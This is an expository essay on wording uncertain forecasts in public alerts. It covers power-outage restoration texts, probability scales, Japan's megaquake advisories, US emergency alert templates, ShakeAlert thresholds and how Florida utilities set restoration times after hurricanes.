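The noon forecast can be worded in many ways. NOAA (2025) lists ranges, percentages, and words such as "likely" among the ways it states uncertainty, and acknowledges that all of them can fall short.

A verbal term, as in "Power will probably be back by 10 pm", is short and natural. It tells the customer that power is more likely than not to return by then, but not how likely that is. Ripberger and colleagues describe a "severity effect", in which people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the outcome is worse. Someone who takes a "slight chance" of showers to mean 1% to 5% may take a "slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10% to 15%. Two neighbours may therefore read "a slight chance of no power overnight" differently if one of them depends on a ventilator. "It is possible" and "there is a chance" are worse, because they are true of almost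 any forecast.

A percentage, as in "There is an 80% chance that your power will be back by 10 pm", gives customers a number to weigh against their own costs. People generally understand the number but can be unsure what it refers to. Without the word "your", a customer might think that 80% of the town will have power by ten, which is how PSEG Long Island's 90% works. "A 20% chance that it will still be off" describes the same forecast but draws attention to the bad outcome, so it may prompt more people to charge their phones. A figure such as 78% looks more precise than a storm forecast is, and rounding it to 80% loses little.

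A frequency, such as "In 8 out of 10 storms like this one, power was back within ten hours", makes clear which events the probability refers to (its reference class). Ripberger and colleagues found no consistent advantage for frequencies over percentages. The form of the frequency can change how large a risk seems, though. In some studies, "1 in 5" seemed a bigger risk than an equal figure such as "20 in 100". A frequency also describes past events, so the utility shouldn't use this wording if the 80% came from a model and nobody has counted similar storms.

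A range such as "Power should be back between 3 pm and 10 pm" quickly shows how uncertain the utility is. This range has a 70% chance of being right, but the sentence doesn't include that figure, and readers may take the two times as absolute limits. People also tend to see a narrower range as a more certain forecast, but narrowing the range for the same forecast makes it less likely to be right. If the probability is spread evenly within each row of the noon forecast, "between 5 pm and 7 pm" has only about a 21% chance of being right.

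Giving a latest time, as in "Power should be back by 10 pm", suits anyone planning around a deadline. However, Ripberger and colleagues cite two studies in which people judged an event more likely towards the end of the period a forecast covered. A customer may therefore expect power at nine or ten, go out for dinner, and leave on a stove that starts heating when power returns at five. In the noon forecast, power is back by six in more than half of the cases where it returns by 10 pm.

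A message can give a best and worst case, such as "It could be as early as 3 pm or as late as 2 am." This prepares people for power to return early or late. But "could" draws attention to the extremes, and some customers will remember only 3 pm, even though power has just a one in ten chance of returning by then. There is also a one in ten chance that the outage will last past 2 am, so a utility that calls times like this the "worst case" will be wrong in a tenth of storms.

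Giving the latest time power should be back, with a percentage attached, is the most useful of these for an outage text. Customers can plan around that time, and the utility can later check whether power was back by then.

### Scales that fix what the words mean

One remedy for vague words is to agree on what they mean. In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who helped run the office that produced the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which was much higher than the official had assumed. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

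In a 1964 essay on "words of estimative probability", Kent proposed a scale that matched phrases to probabilities. "Almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take about 6 points; "probable" 75%, give or take 12; and "chances about even" 50%, give or take 10. "Probably not" would mean 30% and "almost certainly not" 7%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses a similar scale, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "virtually certain" at least 99%.

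The two scales give different words for some of the same claims about the noon outage.

| Claim | Forecast confidence | Kent's scale | IPCC scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power back by 3 pm | 10% | Almost certainly not | Very unlikely |
| Power back by 6 pm | 50% | Chances about even | About as likely as not |
| Power back by 10 pm | 80% | Probable | Likely |
| Power back by 2 am | 90% | Almost certain | Very likely |

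An "almost certain" return of power by 2 am sounds much firmer than a "very likely" one. A scale that defines these terms helps writers use them consistently, which matters when many people draft reports and even more when software fills in templates. But readers will only interpret the terms consistently if they know the scale, and they are unlikely to look it up when they get a text message during a power cut.

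Ripberger and colleagues recommend putting a number in the phrase that describes the likelihood, or directly beside it. In their example, a forecast that storms are "possible" becomes "possible (20% to 30% chance)". The number makes clear what the word means, because readers are more likely to interpret a word on its own to fit what they already believe. The word helps people who are less comfortable with figures, and people tend to prefer having both.

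The same review rates studies of verbal wording in general as low in validity. Experiments on numbers are better at establishing cause, but their participants seldom represent the US population. Craig (2025), in *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures*, found that most existing reviews of risk communication come from health and are biased towards North America and Europe. Adding a number is still a low-risk choice for a utility, since "(80% chance)" takes only 12 characters.

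### Conditions that help and conditions that excuse

A conditional message works only if the customer can check the condition. In the noon outage, where the chance of power by 10 pm is 95% if the wind drops and 35% if it doesn't, most people can hear the wind, although a sheltered garden can be calm while it is still windy at the line on the hill. "Power will be back by 10 pm if we can feed your street from the neighbouring substation" may be accurate, but only the control room can tell whether that has happened. The Lithuanian text had the same weakness, because customers couldn't see the damage across the network that might change their date. When only the utility can check a condition, it should include the odds of that condition in the forecast and report the result in the next update. The condition also needs a time, so that customers know when to stop expecting power by the forecast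 time.

Giving the odds only for the favourable case is also risky. A customer told "a 95% chance by 10 pm if the wind drops" may remember the 95% and forget that it depends on the wind, so the overall 80% should come first.

A more common fault is a condition so broad that it covers any outcome, such as "barring unforeseen complications", which makes the forecast impossible to check. Out of a hundred storms like this one, power would still be off at 10 pm in about twenty. With such a broad condition, the utility could blame complications for all twenty and claim a perfect record. If the condition were "if the wind drops by 5 pm", it could excuse only the roughly 16 in which the wind hadn't dropped by then, and the other four would count as misses.

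Broad disclaimers may not even protect the sender's reputation. Ripberger and colleagues warn that general statements that nobody can know for sure what will happen can undermine trust in a forecast. Their finding in favour of stating uncertainty doesn't extend to such statements, which give no idea of how likely the forecast is to be wrong.

### A message in four parts

A good outage message can state what the utility knows, the forecast with its odds, the condition, and the time of the next update. The table compares a poor version of each part with a better one for the noon outage.

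| Part | Poor version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| What is known | "There is an outage in your area." | "The storm cut power to your street at noon. No crew has inspected the damage yet." |
| Forecast and odds | "Power will be restored at 6 pm." | "Power will probably be back by 10 pm (80% chance). There is a 10% chance that it will still be off at 2 am." |
| Condition | "All times are subject to change." | "Crews can't repair the line in strong wind. If it is still windy at 5 pm, power will probably stay off past 10 pm." |
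| Next update | "We will keep you informed." | "We will text you again at 5 pm, even if nothing has changed." |

The poor version promises a time, then withdraws the promise in the next sentence, and it leaves customers checking their phones all afternoon. The better version includes the fact that no crew has inspected the damage, which explains why the forecast is so wide. The second probability is for people with more to lose from a long outage, such as the fish owner.

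Length is a fair objection, since a standard text message holds 160 characters, but this shorter version keeps all four parts in 147: "The storm cut power to your street at noon. 80% chance it's back by 10 pm, 90% by 2 am. If it's still windy at 5 pm, expect later. Next text: 5 pm." It leaves out the word "probably" and why wind matters, and both could go on a web page.

Now suppose that at 5 pm the wind is still strong and the power is still off. The software reruns the forecast. The chance of power by 10 pm is now about 30%, slightly below the 35% that the noon forecast gave for a windy evening, because five hours have passed without a repair. The new 80% time is 6 am. The update might read:

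"Your power is still off because the wind is too strong for crews to repair the line. At noon we said power would probably be back by 10 pm. That is now unlikely (30% chance). Power will probably be back by 6 am (80% chance) if the wind drops by midnight. We will text you again at 9 pm."

This draft wrongly adds "if the wind drops by midnight" to the 80% figure for 6 am, which already allows for the chance that the wind keeps blowing. The sentence should end at "(80% chance)", and a separate one should follow: "If it is still windy at midnight, expect it to take longer." People easily make such errors when they write templates in a hurry, and software will then repeat them in every storm.

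The update mentions the old time so that people who have both texts know which one is current. It gives the new level as well as the change because people judge a forecast partly by the one before it. Ripberger and colleagues call this the "trend effect". A "moderate" risk worries people more if it used to be "low" than if it used to be "high". The utility should also keep the noon claim in its records. If power isn't back by 10 pm, that claim was a miss, even if the utility replaced it promptly.

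### Japan's advisories of a possible larger earthquake

Japan has an official warning that states there is about a 1% chance of a larger earthquake after one has struck. In 2011, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck off the north-east coast two days before the magnitude 9.0 earthquake and tsunami. Since December 2022, the Japan Meteorological Agency has had the "Off the Coast of Hokkaido and Sanriku Subsequent Earthquake Advisory" for such cases. It has issued the advisory twice, on 9 December 2025 and 20 April 2026.

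A fixed rule triggers the advisory. The first earthquake must have a moment magnitude (a measure based on how far the fault slipped and over what area) of at least 7.0, and it must be in or near the zone where the agency expects a giant one. An earthquake outside the zone counts if the estimated length of its fault is greater than its distance from the zone. The length in kilometres, L, is estimated using log₁₀ L = 0.5 × magnitude − 1.85, which gives about 71 km for the magnitude 7.4 earthquake in April. The advisory isn't strictly an automated message, because the agency examines the earthquake's size and position before issuing it, which took a little over two and a half hours in April.

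The advisory text in the Japan Meteorological Agency's *北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報について* (2026) opens with the statement that the chance of a new large earthquake is thought to be relatively higher than in normal times. The agency then reports that, of 1,529 earthquakes of magnitude 7.0 or more worldwide between 1904 and 2021, 19 were followed within seven days and 500 km by one of at least magnitude 7.8, which it describes as about once in a hundred. It asks people to recheck their preparations and, where a tsunami could reach them, to be ready to leave as soon as they feel shaking or receive a warning. It adds that the advisory does not mean a large earthquake is certain to occur in a particular period.

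This has much of what the four-part message needs. The agency states what happened, gives the odds with their reference class, and ties evacuation to conditions that people can check. But it promises further information only as appropriate and doesn't set a time for the next update. The opening gives a relative risk without a number, so anyone who stops reading there learns that the danger has risen but not that it is still small. Associated Press' *Earthquake sets off brief tsunami alert and a megaquake advisory in northern Japan* (2026) gives the odds as 1% in the following week or so, compared with 0.1% in normal times.

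The Cabinet Office's official English leaflet, *Megaquakes along the Japan and Chishima Trenches* (2025), puts the probability at about one in a hundred, then states that it is therefore "not guaranteed that a large subsequent earthquake will occur". That is true, but "not guaranteed" usually describes something people expect to happen. "Most likely no larger earthquake will follow" would make it clear that one is unlikely.

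The Cabinet Office explains that the one-week period also takes into account how long people can keep up their response. In the historical record, 16 of the 19 larger earthquakes that came within a week did so in the first three days. Someone still on alert on the fourth morning would have faced about a 0.2% chance of a larger earthquake during the rest of the week, although three past cases are too few to make that figure precise. Another eight came between the second week and the end of the month. When the period ended on 27 April, the Cabinet Office and Meteorological Agency's *北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報に伴う特別な注意の呼び掛けの期間の終了について* (2026) reminded people that a large earthquake was still possible.

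No larger earthquake followed within the week on either occasion, as expected with a 1% forecast. Public reaction to such advisories has varied. The Independent (2025) attributed panic buying, cancelled events and closed businesses to the ambiguity of a 2024 advisory for a different stretch of coast, the Nankai Trough.

Responses to the April advisory were calmer, at least in Rikuzentakata, a coastal city in the affected area. Kanno (2026), in *認知度は58％まで向上*, reported the city's survey of 1,000 adults, of whom 47% replied. About 92% of respondents said they understood the advisory at least a little, and 90% wanted it to continue. But only 25% had stayed ready to leave at once, and 31% had done nothing. These results are self-reported and cover only the people who replied. The head of the city's disaster office expects residents to get used to the advisories if they keep passing without incident.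 He is watching whether residents make a habit of checking their supplies or come to assume they needn't do anything.

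## The case for one plain statement, with the uncertainty settled beforehand

A person woken by an emergency alert has to work out from a few lines on a small screen what is happening, whether it affects them and what to do. People who favour a plain statement argue that this is a bad time to give someone a probability. The sender has better data than the public and can weigh the consequences before the emergency starts, so it should decide whether to warn, or which time to publish, and then give people one instruction.

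In *Effective Alerts and Warnings*, Sutton (2025), a sociologist who studies warning messages, told a committee of the US Congress that experience leads people to assume they are safe, so the hard part of a warning is convincing them that this time they aren't. People who doubt a warning look for confirmation before they act, such as by checking the news, ringing a neighbour or going to the window. Researchers call this "milling". It uses up the time the warning was supposed to provide, and a hedge could give people one more reason to wait.

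A sample wildfire alert in PreventionWeb's *Key elements of effective warnings* tells people to leave now by Highway 15, not to use Mountain Road because fire has blocked it, and not to stop to pack. It doesn't mention how likely the fire is to reach them.

### The five parts of a complete warning

Sutton, Olson and Waugh (2023), in *The Warning Lexicon*, offer standard wording for 48 hazards, from blizzards to hostage-takings. They took apart 470 message templates from eight US metropolitan areas, asked 15 hazard specialists to check the content, and had communication experts check the language. The result is a stock of 93 statements about what hazards can do and 112 instructions. A complete message has five parts:

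- the source, a familiar organisation named without an acronym
- the hazard and what it can do to people
- the location
- what people should do
- when they should do it, or when the danger ends

The five parts follow Mileti and Sorensen's 1990 Warning Response Model, under which messages should also sound certain. In *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts*, Olson, Sutton and colleagues (2023) found all five in only 8.5% of the alerts they examined. Wireless Emergency Alerts reach every capable phone in a chosen area of the United States without sign-up. Their limit rose from 90 characters to 360 in 2019, and the longer alerts more often contain all five parts.

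A probability threshold settles the uncertainty before anyone writes the message. Under the original US guidelines, as *The Warning Lexicon* summarises them, an event qualified for an alert if it was severe, required action within the hour, and was either under way or at least 50% likely. Recipients would not learn whether the probability was 50% or 99%. By the cost-loss rule, a 50% threshold suits an action whose cost is half the loss it prevents. Closing the windows against toxic smoke takes almost no effort, so it calls for a much lower threshold.

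The Lexicon does allow some uncertainty. Its blizzard statement lets the writer choose "may" or "will" depending on confidence, but gives no numerical threshold. Its power outage entry covers only planned outages, with a start and end time, and has no template for an outage already in progress. The water failure entry is closer to what a utility needs in a storm, because the writer can give an expected duration or say that nobody yet knows when service will return.

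The same layout can be adapted to the noon outage:

"City Power: STORM OUTAGE in Riverside since 12 PM. Plan to be without power until 11:30 PM. KEEP fridges and freezers closed. CHECK our outage map for updates."

This just fits into a 160-character text. "Plan to be without power until" is an instruction, not a forecast, so it doesn't become false if power returns at six. It can still be bad advice, because a customer who planned for 11:30 pm and is still without power at 2 am has prepared for too short an outage.

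### The New York test

In *The Complete Message is the Best Message*, Sutton, Olson and colleagues (2025) tested the Lexicon's wording against the kind of message agencies already send. They recruited 973 people from New York City and showed each person one message about one of five hazards: a blackout, an infectious disease, a police incident, heavy snow or a chemical release. The message was either incomplete and in the usual style, complete and in the usual style, or built from the Lexicon. That makes 15 combinations, with about 65 people in each if the groups were equal.

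*Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Sutton, 2025) contains the three texts for the police incident. The incomplete one leaves out the sender and the street, and its instructions are to stay inside and lock the doors. The complete one is from NYC Emergency Management and includes the closed stretch of West 51st Street and an instruction to avoid the area. The Lexicon version adds that traffic delays are possible, has its instructions in capitals and ends with a web page for updates.

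People who saw the Lexicon messages understood them better, believed them more, and felt more confident that they could take the recommended action (self-efficacy) than people who saw either of the others. On five further measures the three messages did not differ:

- whether people felt the message applied to them
- whether it helped them decide what to do
- whether they wanted to find out more about what had happened
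- whether they wanted to find out more about what to do
- whether they thought the recommended action would work

The second result is a problem for the argument, since a plain instruction is supposed to make deciding easier. The third and fourth results are also problems, because the urge to look for more information causes milling.

The self-efficacy result is also less firm than the other two positive results. A poster on what appears to be the same experiment (Sutton, Olson and Cain, 2024, in *The Message Design Dashboard*) reports that the Lexicon message and the complete ordinary message both raised self-efficacy above the incomplete one. It claims no difference between those two, whereas the published abstract puts the Lexicon message ahead of both other messages.

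The comparison also can't show which change helped, because several were made at once. In the police example, the messages differ in advice, length and layout as well as completeness. According to Sutton, a repeat with 1,676 people in Detroit, Phoenix, San Diego, St. Louis and Tampa again favoured the Lexicon. *Content Mapping*, by Sutton, Walpole and colleagues, tested the parts separately by removing one at a time from a complete message about a wildfire or a chemical release. The effect of each omission depended on the hazard, so a utility can't assume that the part that matters most in a wildfire also matters most in a power cut.

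The researchers measured what people thought of the messages, not what they did. *The Warning Lexicon* defends this choice by arguing that people reading about an imaginary danger overstate how readily they would act, and that a survey can't reproduce the neighbours, weather or obstacles of a real emergency.

The three message types were not designed to differ in how they stated uncertainty, which is the biggest limit on using the results to choose between plain and hedged messages. Even the Lexicon's police message called the delays "possible". The results are good evidence for naming the sender, the place and the action in a standard format. The four-part outage message could do this and keep its 80%, since the results provide no evidence that including the figure does harm.

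### Earthquake alerts with no person in between

The argument is strongest when people have only seconds to act. An earthquake's fast, mostly harmless waves arrive before the slower, damaging ones, and ShakeAlert uses that head start to estimate the shaking to come.

The Congressional Research Service describes three methods that contribute to the estimate. EPIC and FinDer both use seismometers, but EPIC treats the earthquake as a single point and FinDer as a fault with a length. G-FAST uses satellite positioning stations, which measure how far the ground has moved. The output is a data file called a ShakeAlert Message. According to the Southern California Seismic Network, it contains the estimated magnitude, starting time and epicentre, plus outlines of the areas where the system expects each level of shaking.

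Phone companies and other partners then apply their own thresholds for magnitude, which measures the size of the earthquake, and Modified Mercalli Intensity (MMI), which measures the shaking at a particular place. They send an alert only if both are high enough. USGS's *Earthquake Early Warning on Your Cell Phone* (2026) lists the current thresholds.

| Channel | Minimum magnitude | Minimum expected shaking |
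|---|---|---|
| Wireless Emergency Alerts | 5.0 | Light (MMI 4) |
| iPhone operating system | 4.5 | Light (MMI 4) |
| Android operating system | 4.5 | Weak (MMI 3) |
| MyShake app | 4.5 | Weak (MMI 3) |

ShakeAlert's *Alert Delivery Thresholds* notes that one earthquake may not activate every channel. Two people at the same table, one with an Android phone and the other with an iPhone, can therefore get different treatment if the system forecasts weak shaking there.

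Japan uses two shaking levels instead of a minimum magnitude. The Japan Meteorological Agency issues a public warning when it expects shaking somewhere to reach at least "lower 5" on Japan's intensity scale, and then warns every area where it expects at least 4. The higher level limits how often warnings go out, and the lower one makes each warning cover a wide area. Slow, long-period shaking, which affects tall buildings, can also trigger a warning.

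Any such threshold is applied to an estimate. LAist reported that ShakeAlert first put a Los Angeles earthquake at magnitude 5.0, the minimum for a Wireless Emergency Alert, and that phones had already sounded when it revised the estimate to 4.7 soon afterwards. An alert does not show whether the estimate was well above the threshold or barely met it. USGS reported that the December 2025 alert for a Nevada earthquake that never happened went out through the same channels as alerts for real earthquakes.

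The sender can allow for this error by setting the alert threshold below the level of shaking it wants to warn people about. *How low should we alert* explains that ShakeAlert's method for drawing the alert area doesn't account for how much shaking varies from place to place. If the threshold equals the target level, some people who feel that level of shaking won't get an alert, even when the sender has the earthquake's size and position right. A lower threshold reaches more of them but also sends more "precautionary" alerts to people who feel less than the target level.

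An example with invented numbers shows how this turns a probability into a plain yes or no. Suppose the sender wants to warn everyone who will feel at least moderate shaking (MMI 5), and actual shaking follows a bell curve around the estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.7 intensity units.

| Estimated shaking at the edge of the alert area | Chance of at least MMI 5 there |
|---|---|
| MMI 5 | 50% |
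| MMI 4 | about 8% |
| MMI 3 | about 0.2% |

When the sender lowers the alert threshold from MMI 5 to MMI 4, it decides that people should drop to the floor on an 8% chance. The cost-loss rule supports this if being caught unprepared is at least 13 times as bad as dropping unnecessarily. At MMI 3, it would have to be nearly 500 times as bad. Nobody could do this calculation during the shaking, and almost everyone would reach the same answer at 8%, so people lose little when the sender does it for them.

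Warning time is another reason to set a low threshold for alerts. De Groot of USGS told KRCB, a Northern Californian broadcaster, that alerting at lower shaking levels gives people near the epicentre longer to react, but also sends alerts to people who may never feel anything. On 24 June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Northern California set off alerts to well over a million people, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Too close for comfort* (2026). The alerts reached as far as Oakland and Berkeley because they required only weak shaking. Too many such alerts could lead people to switch them off. Sutton pointed out that someone who switches off alerts because of poor messages at home also won't receive emergency alerts when travelling in another state.

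"Drop, Cover, Hold On" is also not the right instruction for everyone. According to the USGS card, drivers should slow down, pull over and stop, people outdoors should move to an open space, and wheelchair users should lock their wheels before covering their heads. On the coast, people should go to high ground once the shaking ends. The phone alert can be so short only because people can learn these exceptions beforehand, but a visitor who hasn't seen the card gets only the general rule.

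### Choosing a restoration time

For a power cut, the equivalent decision is which restoration time to publish. Exelon's penalty is five units for each hour that power returns after the published time and one unit for each hour that it returns before. This led to choosing the time by which power has a five-in-six chance of being back, about 11:20 pm in the noon outage. The sample text rounds this up to 11:30 pm.

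The extra penalty for very early returns matters more than it seems to. In Exelon's customer surveys, people hardly minded when power came back up to eight hours before the stated time, but they did mind when it came back earlier than that. For errors beyond eight hours, Bogireddy and colleagues double the whole error, not only the part over eight hours, so the penalty jumps from 8 units to 16 at the eight-hour mark.

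Let T be the published time, F(t) the probability that power is back by time t, and f(t) the probability per hour of its returning around t. Moving T slightly later saves 5 units per hour for every outage still going on at T, a share of 1 − F(T). It costs 1 unit per hour for every outage already over, and 1 more for those that ended over eight hours earlier. It also pushes some outages across the eight-hour line, at 8 units each. The best time is where the saving equals the costs:

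5(1 − F(T)) = F(T) + F(T − 8) + 8f(T − 8)

Without its last two terms, the equation gives F(T) = 5/6. Both terms are positive whenever power might return more than eight hours early, so F(T) must then be below 5/6 and the published time must be earlier. The next table shows the solutions for the noon outage under four versions of the charge, assuming the probability is spread evenly within each row of the forecast.

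| Charge when power returns early | Best time to publish | Chance power is back by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per hour throughout | 11:20 pm | 83.3% |
| 1 per hour, and 2 for each hour beyond eight | 10:44 pm | 81.8% |
| 1 per hour, with the whole error doubled beyond eight hours (Exelon) | 9:43 pm | 77.9% |
| Nothing up to eight hours, then 2 per hour for the whole error | 11:00 pm | 82.5% |

Exelon's full penalty makes the published time earlier, moving it from 11:20 pm to 9:43 pm. This lowers the share of storms that would end more than eight hours before the published time from about 14% to about 6%, but raises the share in which power is still off at that time from 17% to 22%. The last row, which is closest to the survey finding that power returning up to eight hours early hardly matters, gives 11 pm. The customer sees one time and cannot know that a detail of the penalty has moved it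 by an hour or more.

A version of the study that covers three utilities uses data from about 34,000 storm outages between January 2022 and January 2024, with more than 200,000 updates. In large storms, the power was still off at the estimated time in 30% of the test cases at one utility, 25% at another and 9% at the third. In medium storms, the range was 14% to 37%. The weights of 5 for late returns and 2 for very early ones draw on customer satisfaction research by the survey company J.D. Power.

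Some of those misses are deliberate, because a perfect forecast under these weights would still be too early about a sixth of the time, or somewhat more with the eight-hour penalty. A rate of 30% is well above that, while 9% suggests the forecasts were padded more than the weights justify. Each figure may also be based on very few storms, since the researchers only ensured that the test data had at least two of each size.

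The results for small storms show the drawback of padding an estimate. In small storms at two of the utilities, a rival design, the FT-Transformer, had a weighted error 44% and 39% lower than the Exelon model's, although Bogireddy and colleagues write that their Exelon model had the lowest weighted error throughout. The Exelon model's estimate was too early in only 2% to 3% of those cases, against 10% to 16% for the FT-Transformer. This was partly because some of its estimates were very late. In 11% to 12% of cases, power returned more than eight hours before the estimated time, which almost never happened with the FT-Transformer. In the same tests, the Exelon model did better on a satisfaction score that counts how often errors occur but ignores their size. A utility that wants to publish a safe time has to decide which of these scores its customers would choose.

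### What the padded time hides

Suppose two streets lose power at noon. On Elm Street, a crew has found a broken pole and expects to finish between 10:30 and 11:30 pm, with every moment equally likely. On Oak Street, nobody has inspected the damage, and the forecast is the noon one used throughout. Both streets have a five-in-six chance of getting power back by 11:20 pm, so both get the same text.

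| | Elm Street | Oak Street |
|---|---|---|
| Chance power is back by 6 pm | 0% | 50% |
| Chance power is back by 11:20 pm | 83% | 83% |
| If it is still off at 11:20 pm | Back within ten minutes | 60% chance it stays off past 2 am |

An Elm Street family can safely go out for the evening and ignore a short delay. On Oak Street, someone with a ventilator should arrange a second battery, and someone deciding whether to throw a party at seven has reason to wait and see. The plain message doesn't let them tell which of these two situations they are in. It also gives the fish owner and the family next door the same instruction, although they have different things to lose and should make different decisions.

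A stated time looks just as firm when no real forecast supports it. A utility could publish "by noon tomorrow" for every outage in the city and miss that time less often than a utility that estimated a time for each street. Customers who notice that power usually returns long before the stated time may start subtracting a few hours from it, including on Elm Street.

As in the four-part message, telling customers whether a crew has inspected the damage gives them some idea of how reliable the 11:20 pm estimate is, even without a percentage. The utility should also store the full forecast behind each published time. If it keeps only the time, the staff who answer the phones will know no more than the callers, and nobody can later check whether the utility met five in six of those times.

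## The case for passing low-confidence messages to a person

If a hurricane has flattened half the lines in a county and the software was trained mostly on thunderstorms, its 80% forecast may mean very little, however the message is worded. Supporters of escalation argue that a person should then find out what has happened, decide what the utility can promise, and take responsibility for the result. Hallenstein and colleagues, the auditors for Florida's utility regulator, say that setting a restoration time after a major storm takes judgement and experience as well as calculation, because the utility has to allow for blocked streets, downed lines and an influx of crews from elsewhere.

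The new facts a person can gather probably matter more than the person's judgement. In the noon outage, the software puts the chance of power returning by 6 pm at 50%. Suppose the cause is equally likely to be a blown fuse or a broken pole, and a dispatcher phones a crew that has just reached the line to find out which it is.

| What the crew finds | Back by 6 pm | Back by 10 pm | Back by 2 am |
|---|---|---|---|
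| Blown fuse | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Broken pole | 5% | 61% | 80% |
| Not known yet (the noon forecast) | 50% | 80% | 90% |

The noon forecast is the average of the two rows above it. After the call, the dispatcher can either give 6 pm as the restoration time with 95% confidence or warn the street that power may be off until 2 am. The software could not have produced either message by rewording its own. But if nobody at the scene answers the phone, the dispatcher has only the software's 50% forecast.

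### How Duke Energy Florida sets a time after a hurricane

On an ordinary day, Duke Energy Florida's software calculates and sends an estimate for each outage. After a major storm, the company still accepts outage reports through the same channels but stops sending customers the automated estimates. According to the audit, it does this because of the high volume of reports.

An estimate based on past repairs assumes that a crew can start soon, so it is less reliable when there are many faults. Suppose a storm causes 1,000 faults, each takes two hours to repair, and the utility has 50 crews. The last customers will wait 40 hours, because the two-hour average does not account for their place in the queue.

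Duke replaces the automated times in stages:

1. Before the storm arrives, models predict high, medium and low outage counts, and staff work out a restoration time for the whole affected area. Only the company sees it.
2. Six to eight hours after the all-clear, assessors go out to inspect a sample of the network. The audit puts the sample at about 10% of facilities in one place, and in another at 160 map squares covering 8% of the territory.
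3. Planning staff combine the sample with reports from repair teams and the outage system, and set one "global" time for everyone.
4. As crews patrol particular lines, planners replace the global time with estimates for smaller areas.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that assessors find 400 broken poles in squares that cover 8% of the territory, which suggests 5,000 in all. At 40 worker-hours per pole, the job needs 200,000 worker-hours. A workforce of 5,000 on 16-hour days supplies 80,000 worker-hours a day, so it would finish in two and a half days.

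A spreadsheet could do that calculation, but the planner may also know that a flooded bridge has stranded half the workforce for the first day. Workers can then put in only 40,000 hours on day one, and the job takes three days. The planner may also suspect that the sample missed the worst-hit town, where the damage is unlike anything in the squares that assessors visited.

Duke makes this switch for a whole event, based on the kind of storm and the number of reports, even if no model has signaled low confidence. This is cruder than the cost-based threshold worked out earlier, but it has the large advantage that the software's misplaced confidence about an unfamiliar storm cannot prevent the switch. But one decision covers easy and hard cases alike, so a customer whose blown fuse a crew is already replacing may get the same distant restoration time as a street with no poles standing. A utility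 could reduce this problem by letting the software send a time wherever a crew has inspected the fault and entered its own estimate.

Estimates made by people need checking as much as those made by software. According to the audit, all five of Florida's investor-owned utilities compare estimated with actual restoration times after a storm, and Duke also retrains its models on each new storm.

### Florida Power & Light and Hurricane Isaias

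Florida Power & Light (FPL), the state's largest utility, works similarly. Its software sends restoration estimates on ordinary days, but staff must issue them after a major storm. In 2019, it aimed to publish an estimated restoration time for the whole system within 24 hours of the storm clearing an area, for each county within 48 hours, and for smaller areas within 72 hours.

The audit also gives a 24-hour goal for all five utilities, counted from when they finish assessing the damage. If Duke's assessors set out eight hours after the all-clear and took a day, the public could get its first restoration time 56 hours after the all-clear and the goal would still be met. FPL's customers should hear sooner, but from people who have seen less of the damage.

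Estimates for smaller areas can help people plan. *Gulf Power Releases Restoration Timeline By Location; EREC Making Big Progress* (2020) lists the restoration times that Gulf Power, a sister company of FPL in the Florida Panhandle, gave its customers after Hurricane Sally. The time was midnight on Sunday for the town of Century, midnight on Monday for customers north of Kingsfield Road, and midnight on Tuesday for those south of it, including Pensacola Beach. A single safe time for the county would have been midnight on Tuesday, two days too late for a family in Century deciding when to come home.

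Storm procedures were little tested in 2025. Extreme weather barely affected Florida that year, so utilities were still applying lessons from the 2024 hurricanes, according to a staff memo in the Florida Public Service Commission's *Internal Affairs Agenda* (2026). In *Florida Public Service Commission Hurricane Workshop*, Fountain (2026) describes three streams of automated alerts in Duke's current procedure: a first notice that Duke knows about the outage, updates with restoration times, and a notice that power is back. In a large storm, staff can turn off the second and third streams, and the automated time in the first, and write their own messages instead. FPL's plans for artificial intelligence, which Pankratz (2026) listed in *FPSC Hurricane Preparedness Workshop*, cover damage assessment, crew allocation and paperwork, but not writing to customers.

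Hurricane Isaias struck the Florida Panhandle on 9 October 2026. That night, neither FPL nor a local cooperative had a restoration schedule for each county because crews could not yet inspect the damage safely, according to the Hindustan Times' *Florida power outage updates amid Hurricane Isaias*. The next day, FPL set a target of restoring power to 95% of affected customers by the end of Monday 12 October. FPL reported that it had restored power to over 85% on Monday and over 95% on Tuesday (*All Releases and Stories*, 2026).

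FPL seems to have missed its target by less than a day. About 48,000 of its customers had no power at the start of Tuesday, according to Diario Las Américas' *Florida aún tiene miles de residentes sin electricidad tras el huracán Isaías*. That is 11% of the 435,000 customers the storm affected, and the target allowed for 5%. Work was nearly finished in six of the eight counties. In the other two, Escambia and Santa Rosa, FPL had found more damage to trees and lines than it first expected.

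This is a respectable result for a target time set within about a day of landfall, although we can't tell from one storm whether software would have done worse. It also shows the limits of human judgement, because the people who set the target did not yet know how bad the damage was in the two counties that caused the miss. The 95% was a share of customers, so it was not a probability for any one street in Escambia.

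### What a holding message has to contain

After a utility withdraws its automated estimates, customers still want information while staff work out a better one. Many utilities use the word "assessing" during this time. At New York State Electric & Gas, it means that the company knows an outage may be affecting the customer and has not finished investigating the repairs. The company uses the word both on ordinary days and in severe weather, so a customer can't tell whether to expect an estimate in an hour or in two days.

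Duke's custom messages do better. In some, the company tells customers that damage assessment is under way; in others, it tells them when to expect a restoration time, which it calls an "ETA for ETR". On the morning of 11 October, after Hurricane Milton, when more than 850,000 outages remained, Duke Energy Florida (2024) promised to issue restoration times for all customers that afternoon. When the company announced those times, Fountain, its storm director, told customers to expect power back "within days – not weeks".

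For the noon outage, a useful holding message might read:

"City Power: We know your power is out. Crews are checking storm damage, so we don't know yet when it will be back on. Plan for an evening without power. We'll text you again at 5 pm."

At 154 characters, this message fits in a standard text. The first sentence saves the customer from reporting the outage again. The second explains why the message gives no restoration time, which makes the omission easier to accept, and warns that the damage may be serious. The message includes planning advice because people have to decide about dinner and batteries whether or not the utility has a forecast. The utility must send the update promised in "Next text: 5 pm" even if it has learnt nothing by then.

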